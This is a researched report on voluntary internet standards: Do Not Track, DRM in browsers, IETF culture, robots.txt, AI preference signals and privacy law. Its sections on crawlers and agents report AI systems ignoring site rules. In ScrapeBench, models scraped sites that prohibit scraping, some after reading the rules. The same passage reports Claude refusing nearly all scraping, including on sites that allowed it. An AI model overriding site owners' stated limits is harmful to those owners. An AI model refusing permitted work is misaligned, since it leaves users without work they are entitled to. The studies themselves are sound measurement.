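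The change took some time to work. A backlog of objections built up during the trial period, until the Advisory Board asked the Team in August 2022 to handle them in parallel, according to the W3C's history of the reform. The W3C's index of Council reports includes an objection that was overruled, about a reference to an ISO document in a specification for digital credentials, and one that was upheld, about declaring obsolete an old interface for making phones vibrate. Board and Architecture Group members could end up judging objections to their own proposals, so the W3C group that drafted the 2025 rules proposed letting them join such discussions but not vote.

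Members also have a last resort. If more than 5% of them ask for an appeal, the whole membership votes on the decision.

### Do Not Track

In 2007 ten consumer groups asked the FTC to keep a list of the internet domains that advertisers use to track people across sites, which anyone could download to limit the tracking. The version that reached the W3C, Do Not Track, was a signal. When a user turned it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to its requests for pages and adverts but did not block anything. Doty (2020), in *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, calls the mechanism expressive rather than self-enforcing, because it works only if the many parties that receive the signal cooperate.

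Firefox and Internet Explorer both shipped the Do Not Track signal in March 2011, after FTC staff had backed the idea. Mozilla needed only 13 lines of code to send the signal, but nobody had yet settled what a site should do on receiving it. That April, the W3C held a workshop at Princeton for about a hundred people. The organisers asked them to hum in support of one of three meanings of "tracking": all tracking, only tracking for targeted advertising, or a broad definition with listed exceptions. Support split about evenly. The organisers then asked which of the three would be unacceptable as a starting point, and nobody rejected the broad definition with exceptions.

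Resnick later recommended asking that kind of question. Here it produced an answer within minutes, but the answer did not last. The working group that followed kept growing through 2012, and many of the newcomers represented advertising companies that had not agreed to anything at Princeton.

Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, reconstructed the group's work from its records and interviews with participants. By March 2014 the group listed 99 participants from 42 organisations and seven invited experts, including browser makers, advertising firms and their trade associations, privacy campaigners and academics. Its original charter had set an end date of July 2012, but by March 2014 it had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, and seven multi-day meetings after the first.

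They divided the work into two documents. One defined the signal, and the other, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Brookman, West and colleagues, 2013), defined what a site had to do in response. Its editors included Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a campaign group, and Heather West of Google.

The two sides defined tracking differently. If a woman with the Do Not Track setting turned on read ten articles about cars on ten unrelated sites, one advertising company might have adverts on all of them. Under the draft of June 2013, the company would be tracking her if it kept any record of those visits that it could link to her or her browser, and it could do so only for a few permitted purposes. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which represents the main advertising associations, proposed a narrower definition that covered only the list of sites she had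 visited. The company could give her a score for interest in cars, delete the addresses and keep the score. An engineer from Yahoo explained that cookie number 1234 might score 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could then keep showing her car adverts even with the setting on.

*Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (Schunter and Swire, 2013) describes the attempts at compromise. Mozilla, Stanford researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, suggested placing each user in a group of at least 1,024 people with similar interests, so that advertisers could target the group without identifying anyone in it. The advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up the unique identifiers they used to sort people into them. Another plan would have removed browsing details from the data used for marketing, but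 advertisers wanted to keep the same details for about a year to prove that adverts had run, and for up to seven years for their accounts. Consumer advocates concluded that the companies would delete very little.

Schunter and Swire, who chaired the group, rejected the DAA's text in July 2013 and kept the June draft as the basis for further work. The DAA left the group in September.

### How the default setting ended the bargain

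The advertisers had earlier been willing to do more. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance promised to add browsers' Do Not Track signals to its own opt-out system within nine months. Three months later, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. The working group agreed in June that browsers should not send it by default, but the W3C could not force Microsoft to comply.

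By April 2013, fewer than 2 million people in a country of more than 300 million had used the industry's own opt-out. That July, the general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau told the group that 20 to 25% of users were now sending Do Not Track, that the figure would soon approach 50%, and that treating the signal as an opt-out was "no longer tenable".

Suppose an advertising company reaches 100 million people and earns €1 a month more from each of them by targeting its adverts. If 1% opt out, honouring their choice costs the company €1 million a month, which it may gladly pay to keep regulators away. If 25% opt out, the cost rises to €25 million a month, but the company gains no more goodwill from regulators. Such a company can sincerely promise to respect an opt-out signal and then abandon the promise as more people use it.

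The advertisers had a reasonable argument that the signal is weak evidence of what a user wants if a browser, an antivirus program or a hotel's wireless router can switch it on. The group itself agreed in May 2013 that the signal should reflect an "explicit choice made by a user", Consumer Watchdog reported. But a person who has never opened the settings menu has not chosen to be tracked either. Somebody has to decide what to assume about people who have made no choice, and knowing how browsers work does not help much with that decision.

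The group went on without the DAA and brought both documents to candidate status, but hardly any companies implemented them. Citing the lack of deployment, it closed in January 2019 and published its work as notes, which are not standards. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because sites could use the signal to help tell one browser from another. By then Apple and Mozilla were building tracker blocking, which needs no cooperation from advertisers, into their browsers. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher in the group, had expected this, telling AdExchanger during the talks that browsers' technical powers had shifted the leverage to consumers. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, relies on state privacy laws instead.

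Tene and Hughes put much of the blame on procedure, citing vague rules on representation, issues that reopened as soon as the group closed them, and an organisation of engineers trying to manage lawyers. These faults surely slowed the work. They explain the advertisers' refusal less well, because the advertisers changed their position when the share of users sending the signal rose, while the W3C's procedure stayed the same.

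### Copy protection in the browser

Film studios require streaming services to use software that prevents copying, known as digital rights management (DRM). In the early 2010s, most services did this with plug-ins that viewers had to install. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) gives web pages a standard way to pass encrypted video to a decryption module in the browser. The standard covers only this interface, and companies such as Google and Microsoft supply their own modules, which stay secret. The W3C took on EME in 2013.

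Supporters argued that Netflix and the sports leagues would not stream without copy protection, so a browser that lacked it would need plug-ins (quoted in InfoQ, 2017). The W3C added that hundreds of millions of people wanted to watch such videos and should be able to do so safely.

The EFF objected that browsers would take control from their users and give it to remote parties. The Free Software Foundation's *Tim Berners-Lee approves Web DRM* (2017) makes the same complaint and adds that EME weakens security and privacy. EME also posed a more specific legal problem. Since 1998, US law has prohibited people from breaking copy protection, with narrow exceptions, even if they do not infringe copyright. A security researcher who published a flaw in the decryption module might therefore face a lawsuit, as might a programmer who bypassed the module to adjust a film's colours for colour-blind viewers.

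Once it was clear that the W3C would go ahead with EME, the EFF offered to drop its opposition in return for a covenant. Members would promise not to use the laws on copy protection against people whose conduct was otherwise lawful, but would keep their right to sue for copyright infringement. The W3C already had a model for this, since members who work on a standard must agree to license their relevant patents free of charge. Enough members opposed the covenant to prevent agreement, and the W3C's leaders did not make it a condition. Berners-Lee approved EME without it on 6 July 2017.

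The EFF appealed, arguing that the Director could not properly overrule the objections because nobody had ever asked the membership about a covenant. More than 5% of members supported a vote. Mercier (2017), announcing the vote for the W3C, told members they could approve or reject the decision to publish EME, or abstain. The ballot still had no option for a covenant, so a member that wanted both EME and protection for researchers could not vote for both.

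The vote was 108 in favour and 57 against, with 20 abstentions. Supporters made up 58.4% of the total, or 65.5% excluding abstentions. The W3C published the standard in September, and the EFF resigned. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) complains that the vote was secret and that the outcome was settled once the film studios and Netflix insisted on it.

EME did fairly well on throughput legitimacy because it had public drafts, an appeal and a vote, although the vote left out the question of the covenant. It did worse on input legitimacy because the voters were paying member organisations, few of which represented viewers or security researchers. As for output legitimacy, viewers got video without plug-ins, but researchers were left with the legal risk.

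The W3C's leaders could have asked for more in return for approving EME, but nobody can know whether refusing to publish it would have secured the covenant. All the major browsers had shipped some form of EME by 2015, and Berners-Lee argued correctly in early 2017 that the W3C had no power to keep copy protection off the web. But EME's supporters had spent four years seeking the W3C's approval, so they presumably valued it. The EFF listed the W3C's contributions as its patent pool, its staff and its "moral authority". Netflix and the studios might have accepted the covenant, or they might have left, as the browser makers did when they founded the WHATWG.

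### Three years among the engineers

The EFF had lawyers, a budget and W3C membership. Many people who might object to a standard have none of these, and for them, how the members of a working group treat them can matter as much as the group's rules.

Cath-Speth (2021), in *Changing Minds and Machines*, studied how the IETF received a small group of human rights advocates. Three of them had started a research group in 2015 at the IETF's sister organisation, the Internet Research Task Force. The research group grew to about 75 people, roughly a third each from industry, campaign groups and universities. Cath-Speth did three years of fieldwork between 2017 and 2020. She took part in 13 IETF meetings for her doctorate, five in person, took minutes for working groups, followed as many as 20 mailing lists and interviewed 65 people. Thirty-five of the interviewees worked directly on human rights,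 and the other 30 took part in the IETF more broadly.

She found that confrontation was a normal way of working and that many engineers were proud of it. The official guide for newcomers warned that participants could be direct to the point of rudeness, and veterans told beginners not to take it personally. In one case, advocates reviewed a draft on checking domain name owners against local law. They feared governments would use such checks to stop critics from publishing. An engineer advised the working group to ignore their text as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction from the working group's purpose", and said he would write no more on the topic.

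Under the IETF's own rule, someone should have answered the objection. An engineer could have argued that governments already had other ways to censor, or that the draft only described a format. Calling the text a distraction left the objection unanswered. Many of the advocates came from policy work, where people expect diplomacy, so the effect on them was predictable. One told Cath-Speth that she would rather not take part if she had to defend her character on a mailing list before anyone would listen.

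Cath-Speth concludes that the habit mainly puts off women, people from the global South and those without an engineering background. Socialising has a similar effect, since much of the real business at meetings happens in corridors and bars. One woman who worked on human rights said she felt out of place, and perhaps unsafe, drinking in a room with hundreds of men. But socialising can also help engineers work together. An interviewee described how engineers from Comcast and Verizon, two rival internet providers, got to know each other over beer and could later phone for help when a network failed. An employer's name also matters. Another interviewee thought it reasonable that people listen more carefully to someone from Cisco on routing, which may partly explain why familiar names attracted readers in Simcoe and Waguespack's study.

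Some participants replied to Cath-Speth that blunt argument produces better protocols and that too much sensitivity would make people hide their disagreements. A senior engineer said the IETF could not explain to the entire planet why each idea was bad, so it was right that people had to make an effort. Others agreed with Cath-Speth. One remembered looking out from the stage at a plenary and seeing mostly "old white guys". He thought the organisation suited them and few others.

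Participants also disagree about what counts as evidence. Motherboard reported that women at the IETF once put forward many female candidates for leadership positions and that none was chosen. One participant saw this as a clear case of systemic bias, while another accepted that bias might explain some of the decisions but not all. Campaigners disagree too. CDT, which first joined the W3C in 1997 and has attended the IETF since 2001, told the UN human rights office that open standards bodies had shown a willingness to take up human rights (CDT, 2023).

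Both views may be right, since CDT has had two decades to learn the customs and can pay people to keep attending. Cath (2021) told a meeting of network operators that people confuse open procedures with an accessible culture. In a chapter in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) applies this to the European Union, which increasingly relies on standards bodies to carry out its regulations.

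### Reviewing protocols for human rights

The advocates' main product was a set of questions to help protocol designers check their drafts for possible harm. RFC 8280, which Niels ten Oever and Cath wrote in 2017, contains these questions and connects technical features of protocols with rights such as privacy and free expression. RFC 9620, by Gurshabad Grover and ten Oever, updated the guidelines in 2024. A reviewer who used them on the Lisbon booking would ask, for instance, who can read the friend's passport number on its way to the hotel, and whether someone could use the agent's identifier to block certain travellers.

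This checklist applies the wider frame that Werle and Iversen recommend. Its weakness is that both documents come from the research group and do not represent IETF consensus, so a working group may decline to answer the questions, as the advocates discovered.

RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, has a stronger sponsor, the Internet Architecture Board, which published it in 2020. Mark Nottingham wrote it for the Board. It advises the IETF to favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others, much as the W3C's HTML group had put users before browser makers. It uses "end users" to mean the people whose activities a protocol ultimately supports, so the end users of a router-management protocol are the people using the network, not the technicians. On that reading, the traveller's interests come before those of her agent's maker and the hotel's software company.

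The principle is easier to apply when a user's interests conflict with a company's than when two users' interests conflict. The traveller wants her agent to book quickly, her friend wants the hotel to delete the passport number, and both are end users. Nottingham advises minimising the harm in such conflicts and consulting groups that represent users to learn what they need. If those groups stay away because they find the meetings unbearable, engineers will have to guess what users need.

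### What close observation adds

In the email data that Khare and colleagues analysed, the engineer's reply dismissing the advocates' review would count as a connection between them. Only a person who reads the message can tell that it was meant to end the conversation. Interviews can also reach people who stopped writing, whose silence the statistics cannot explain. In the Do Not Track group, the figures for calls and meetings show that the work dragged on, but the advertisers' statement about 20 to 25% of users shows when and why a bargain became impossible.

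These detailed accounts depend on insiders. Cath-Speth co-wrote RFC 8280 and had worked for a human rights organisation at the IETF before her doctorate. Doty was a member of the W3C's staff when reporting on the Princeton workshop in *Web Tracking and User Privacy Workshop*. Schunter and Swire's memorandum defends a decision they had made themselves. Insiders do not always agree about the same events. Swire praised the group's professional tone since his arrival in late 2012, whereas Tene and Hughes, who thank only six interviewees, describe hardball rhetoric and combat tactics.

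Cath-Speth discloses her role and kept interviewing after new themes had stopped appearing, so that she would hear from critics as well as supporters. She takes the engineers' irritation as a sign that she was asking the right questions, but the wrong questions could also have irritated them. Her interviews give good reason to think that confrontation drives some people away, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether the IETF loses more of them than a politer organisation with higher fees. There are few other studies to check her findings against. Mason (2019), in *‘Lowering your standards’?*, found very little empirical research on whether the W3C's procedures are legitimate.

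### When the parties that must comply lose by complying

The two W3C disputes went through much the same procedure at the same organisation, and some of the same groups took part in both.

| | Do Not Track | Encrypted Media Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Advertising companies | Browser makers and streaming services |
| What acting meant for them | Lost revenue | Customers who could watch without plug-ins |
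| Who objected most | Those who had to act | Campaigners and security researchers |
| Result at the W3C | Closed without a standard | Recommendation, by 108 votes to 57 |
| Use | Most recipients ignored the signal | All major browsers |

Strong objections did not stop EME, because nobody needed the objectors' cooperation. The chairs supported the June draft of Do Not Track, and the comments they quote suggest that campaigners, academics and an engineer from Apple did too. The draft still failed, because the objectors were the companies that would have had to implement it. These cases fit the view that a fair procedure can make a standard more legitimate without giving anyone a reason to follow it, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

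Nottingham (2026) argues in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* that powerful companies cannot do as they please in open standards bodies, because competitors, experts and campaigners scrutinise their proposals. Scrutiny is a good defence against a bad proposal, but it is much less useful when a company wants nothing to happen, because the company can answer every question and still decline to act.

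Digital News Asia's *Web Consortium's failures show limits of self-regulation* concludes that bodies such as the W3C can never legitimately settle questions of public policy, which goes too far. If the advertisers had stood to lose little, a voluntary definition of tracking might have served everyone well, and lawmakers can at least see from the working group's records where the two sides disagreed. A more useful test is whether the losing party can ignore the rule without anyone noticing or being able to respond.

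A service can enforce some agent permission rules itself, but others depend on the agent's maker to comply. A hotel's booking system can reject an expired token without the maker's cooperation. A rule that the maker must delete a friend's passport number works like Do Not Track, since the hotel cannot see whether the maker has obeyed and the maker may profit from keeping the number. A signal by which a hotel asks agents to stay away also depends on the maker's compliance. If one hotel in a hundred sends it, agent makers can easily agree to respect it. If half do, perhaps because a popular booking system switches it on by default, the makers will have the same reason to reconsider that advertisers had in 2013.

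## Measurements of whether voluntary rules are followed

Researchers can count how many companies adopt a standard and how many act on the signals it defines. Do Not Track failed after obeying it became expensive, but a standard can go unused for years even when hardly anyone objects to it.

### Security upgrades that few people opposed

HTTP sends web pages unencrypted, so someone on the network between a traveller and a hotel's site can read her card number or change the price she sees. HTTPS, specified in 2000, prevents this. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all, according to Bucknall and colleagues. To offer HTTPS, a site needed a certificate, a file that proves its identity. Certificates cost money and were hard to install, even for people who knew the field, and a hotel without one rarely noticed any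 harm.

Free certificates, browser warnings and the US order for federal websites eventually made HTTPS common, but they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The federal order did not apply to hotels, so it could have influenced them only indirectly. The other two affected hotels directly, because the service Let's Encrypt issued certificates for free and automated most of the work, and browsers warned guests when a hotel's website was not encrypted.

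Other upgrades still have far to go:

| Upgrade | Purpose | Introduced | Level in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Provides many more internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Lets a computer detect a forged answer when it looks up a site's address | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a block of addresses | 2012 | About 50% coverage |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because they measure different things. In each case, though, an early adopter takes on extra work immediately and gains little until others follow. A network that moves to IPv6 must keep IPv4 running, because the two are incompatible. A site that signs its address records with DNSSEC is no safer if its visitors' computers never check the signature. Browser warnings pushed site owners to adopt HTTPS, but no browser warning has done the same for DNSSEC.

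Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official toolkits copy the browser warning and alert users when their agents connect to an unverified server. The companies that maintain the toolkits would then have influence over hotels that run servers, similar to the influence browser makers had over websites.

### What robots.txt can express

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and downloads the pages it finds. In 1994, a year after the first known crawler appeared, developers proposed that every site post its rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The IETF did not publish the convention as a standard, RFC 9309, until 2022, after most of the web had followed it for decades.

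The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each may or may not visit. For example, a hotel could let Google's crawler visit every page and disallow all others from its booking pages. Many sites also include an instruction to wait between requests, although that instruction is not part of RFC 9309.

*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, lists the existing file's limits. A site cannot use robots.txt to allow search indexing but refuse AI training, or to set a price. The file also cannot verify that a program calling itself GPTBot, the name of OpenAI's training crawler, really comes from OpenAI. It does not block anyone, so a crawler that ignores it gets the page anyway. These limits follow plainly from the file's design, though anyone promoting a successor has an interest in stressing them.

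Even so, site owners have used the file heavily. In April 2023, restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in large web collections. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

### Whether crawlers obey the file

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy site run by their university, Duke. They used four versions for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing, the second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third barred crawlers from all but one directory, and the fourth barred them from the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules. Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single directory and 26%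 for the full ban.

Individual bots differed widely, as some of the best-known ones show:

| Bot | Operator promised to obey | Delay | One directory | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
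| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

A public promise to comply seems to predict fairly well whether a bot obeys a full ban, though Applebot is a clear exception. The compliance scores for the delay rule are less informative, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule was introduced.

The method may also make bots look less obedient than they were. Under the full ban, a bot's score was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself. Kim and colleagues dropped bots that made fewer than five requests under any version, so the results would exclude a bot that read the ban once and left. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers re-read the file within a week, so some may still have been following an older version. Impostors are also a problem because anyone can give a program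 the name of a permitted bot.

### Agents that fetch pages for a user

An agent looking for a room in Lisbon opens a hotel's page because a traveller asked it to, whereas a crawler roams the web without a user's request. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how AI services behave when they open pages for users. Between September and November 2026, they put pages containing unguessable codes on two of their own sites, asked the services questions about the pages, and matched each answer to the requests in the sites' logs.

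Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested the file. They found no robots.txt request from xAI's fetcher either, but it identifies itself as an ordinary browser, so they could not have recognised one with certainty. xAI's fetcher also sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks. Both test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment did not test whether the fetchers would obey a ban.

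OpenAI seems to have changed its practice. In early 2025, programs using the name ChatGPT-User read the full ban at Duke and requested nothing else, and Kim and colleagues listed the bot among those whose operators promised to obey. OpenAI now states in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to the bot, because a person starts each request. Site owners who relied on the earlier promise had no way to enforce it.

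Chen and colleagues also tested two older instructions that sites send with their pages. The first is to wait before trying again after an error, and no service waited the ten seconds the researchers requested. The second limits how long a program may keep a copy of a page. OpenAI reused pages for about half an hour whatever the limit was, while Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered from copies a day old or more. In mid-October, Anthropic began to fetch a new copy if the test site had forbidden storing the page, but xAI did not. If the traveller's agent ignored such a limit, it could quote her yesterday's price of 148 euros for a room that now costs 170.

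*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested the models instead of the companies' fetchers. It gave six models a simple tool for downloading pages and told them to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. When the instruction didn't mention rules, five of the six models followed the sites' rules on almost no sites, and Grok followed them on 11%. Some models looked up a site's rules and downloaded the page anyway. When the instruction included the text of the rules, GPT, Claude and Gemini each followed them on more than 70% of sites.

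These figures measure compliance with terms of service as well as robots.txt. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, which are written for lawyers. A robots.txt file that banned just one AI crawler counted as a prohibition for all six models. The 180 human participants complied about as rarely as the models did, though they more often refused to scrape sites that allowed it.

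When Imperial and colleagues told the models to ignore the rules, Claude refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5% of the sites that did not. This suggests that some of the apparent compliance was a reaction to the wording of the instruction.

Together, the two studies suggest that the rule has to be built into the software around the model. Anthropic's own fetcher reads robots.txt almost every time, but an Anthropic model with a plain download tool ignored nearly every prohibition. A developer who builds a travel agent on the same model does not automatically get the fetcher's behavior.

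### Is an agent acting for a person a crawler?

OpenAI holds that robots.txt applies to automatic crawling and not to fetches started by a person, and there is a good argument for this. A traveller can open a hotel's page in her browser, which has never had to consult robots.txt, and it would be strange if she lost that freedom by asking software to read the page aloud or translate it. Applying robots.txt to such fetches would also let a hotel block tools that some disabled guests depend on.

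Anthropic, by contrast, applies robots.txt to user requests too. Publishers have a good argument for this approach. A person who visits the hotel's page sees its photographs and other offers, while an agent may take one price and leave. The hotel pays to serve the page for each request, even if the agent sends six, and may never meet the customer.

The comparison with a browser also fails because a service may reuse the pages it fetches. In every completed trial of the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Chen and colleagues found that a page fetched for one customer could be used to answer another customer's question. A page fetched for the traveller may therefore serve other customers too, which is closer to what a search engine does. A sensible rule could depend on what the service does with the page. A service that shows it to one user and then deletes it would have a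 strong claim to the same freedom as a browser, while one that stores it for other customers would have to follow the rules for crawlers. However, hotels could not check which of these a service was doing.

Neither side's argument applies well to booking. Robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch, but a hotel might let an agent read its prices and still want to decide whether the agent can reserve a room.

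### Traffic figures from companies that sell protection

How much the dispute matters depends on how many visits agents make. Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against bots. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, collected several and warned that they are not directly comparable, because each company sees only its own network. DataDome reported that AI accounted for 1.7% of requests in June 2026. Ruishu, a Chinese security company, estimated that AI agents drove 8–12% of traffic. Cloudflare reported that over half of the traffic reaching sites on its network in 2026 did not come from human users.

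The companies may have measured accurately, but customers who worry about bots are more likely to buy their products, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. Their customers may also attract more bots than other sites do. These problems probably affect figures on what agents do less than figures on how many there are. HUMAN Security found that 79% of agent visits in June 2026 were to product and search pages and only 2.3% were to checkout and payment pages. If that holds more widely, the agents that visit hotel sites mostly look at prices and seldom pay.

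### The AI Preferences working group

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to give publishers a common way to state how AI systems may use their material. Under its August 2026 draft, a hotel could write "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. If the hotel states nothing, its preference is "unknown", and each AI company decides how to treat it. The Do Not Track group argued over the same problem of what to assume about people who have made no choice.

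The IETF group working on AI usage preferences has deliberately left out enforcement. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, adds that the group does not try to authenticate crawlers or check whether they comply. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on how bots can prove who they are.

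Even without enforcement, agreement has been hard to reach. The group planned to finish in 2025, but its last call for comments that September drew fundamental objections. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes the main one, that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so refusing it would be like forbidding a particular programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a publisher who refused "AI" might unintentionally drop out of search results.

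The editors then proposed categories based on what a system produces. One covered the training of large general-purpose models, another covered AI-generated answers, and a third covered search results that link to the source and quote it word for word. The category for answers soon proved difficult too. According to minutes published by the IETF (2026), the group had removed many of the contentious terms by March and was making progress at special meetings but little between them. An AI-generated account of the same session, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), also mentions a concern that search engines might use their power to demand consent to training as a condition of appearing in results.

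The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group had moved its deadline to August 2026, but that month's draft still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus. The draft had only two categories, training and search. A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), reports that a category for AI answers was back by the end of October and that the work was still unfinished.

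*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that in late October Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a different proposal, written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. The proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, needs no new grammar. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt rule but replaces the crawler's name with a word for a purpose, such as training. Kelley submitted the text to the IETF as an individual, and the working group has not adopted it.

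The companies can give the signal authority faster than the group could. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that sites that used two older tags to opt out of Microsoft's AI will lose that protection from 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new one. Rijo also reports that at Google the signal will cover some uses of pages in Gemini's answers, so it may have a wider effect there than elsewhere. The companies have set different dates for honouring the signal, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers will still depend on the companies' goodwill.

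The four probably found it easier to agree on training because several of them already let sites refuse it, each in its own format. Rights over AI answers are more contentious because publishers want the visits that the answers replace. The new signal also does little for a hotel worried about booking agents, because an agent that reports a room price is not training a model.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

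Global Privacy Control (GPC) is almost the same signal as Do Not Track, with the line "Sec-GPC: 1" in place of "DNT: 1". But California's privacy law gives residents a right to stop companies from selling or sharing their data, and the state's regulations require companies covered by the law to treat GPC as a valid request to stop. The law covers companies that have at least $25 million in yearly revenue, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling such data.

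California has punished companies for ignoring Global Privacy Control (GPC). In August 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of failing to honour GPC, among other things. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined another retailer, Tractor Supply, $1.35 million for violations that included ignoring such signals. That month California, Colorado and Connecticut also announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to disregard GPC.

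In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from California in August 2025 with GPC on to measure how the sites responded. The advertising industry has two formats that sites can use to record a visitor's choice for advertisers. Of the sites using the older format, 46.6% recorded an opt-out, as did 47.2% of those using the newer one. An earlier study found only 15% for the newer format in April 2024. Earlier results for the older format ranged from 12.5% to 50% across different samples, so it is uncertain whether its rate has improved.

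These rates are probably higher than those for the web as a whole, because sites that install such a format are already trying to handle opt-outs. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports a broader crawl of the top 25,000 sites in November 2023, which found 2,987 that offered some way to opt out and 814 that honoured GPC. Many of the others may not have been subject to the law. But *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that almost 30% of the sites very likely to be covered lacked an opt-out link, although some of these offered another way to opt out.

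Tracking can continue after a site records a user's choice to opt out. Aziz and Wilson tried several ways of opting out and found that 57–64% of sites then loaded fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to another company. Only 5–7% stopped loading them entirely. More than 80% of the advertisers never received a record in either format. Some of the continued tracking may be lawful, because a site can still share data with companies contracted to use it only on the site's behalf, but researchers cannot see those contracts.

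Roughly half of these sites recognized GPC, which is still far better than the response to Do Not Track, a signal most recipients ignored. The law is the most obvious explanation, but other differences between the signals could also explain the gap. GPC requires less of companies, which may still collect data for their own use. It was also introduced later, when many sites had bought software that can process an opt-out automatically. A better test would send GPC to the same sites from California and from a state without such a law, but Aziz and Wilson visited only from California.

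The fines alone can hardly explain the difference. In the earlier example, an advertising company lost €1 million a month by honouring the choice of 1% of its users, and Tractor Supply's fine was only slightly more than that monthly loss. Companies may fear repeated investigations or bad publicity more than the fine, or their lawyers may tell them to follow the law.

Advertisers stopped supporting Do Not Track when they expected half of all users to send it, and GPC may soon face a similar test. From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. If many more people then send the signal, companies will have as much reason to resist as they had in 2013, but they will now risk a penalty for doing so.

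## Laws and court rulings that give standards force

California's fines over Global Privacy Control put legal pressure behind a technical specification. Legislators and judges have several other ways to do this, some of which require companies to use a particular method while others only make one method legally safer than the rest.

### Orders, purchases, presumptions and reasonable care

A government can order people to use a standard. In April 2024 the US Department of Justice issued a rule requiring state and local governments to make their websites meet version 2.1 of the W3C's accessibility guidelines, although the W3C had published version 2.2 the previous October.

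European payment law specifies a required result but not how to achieve it. When someone pays online, their bank must normally get their approval for that exact amount and payee, with exceptions for small sums and for payees on their trusted list. If an AI agent pays a Lisbon hotel for a traveller, the traveller's bank may have to ask them to confirm the payment, regardless of what the agent's own protocol requires.

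Governments can also require that the products they buy meet a standard. Only firms that want government business have to comply, though a vendor will often sell the same version to all its customers. These requirements fail when compliant products are late and expensive, as happened with the US government's order to buy OSI networking equipment. NIST, the US standards agency, has an initiative on agent standards but cannot compel private companies to follow them, so federal purchasing is one way its work could gain force.

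Under a presumption of compliance, a company that follows the standard is treated as obeying the law unless someone shows otherwise, though it may also comply in other ways. Under a similar law that Ohio adopted in 2018, a business sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The card industry's PCI DSS counts only if the business also follows another framework listed in the law.

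Even without a statute, courts can give a standard weight when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Following the industry's usual practice helps a defendant but does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. By the same logic, a booking company whose tokens were stolen might have to explain why it had ignored the IETF's advice to bind each token to the program it was issued to.

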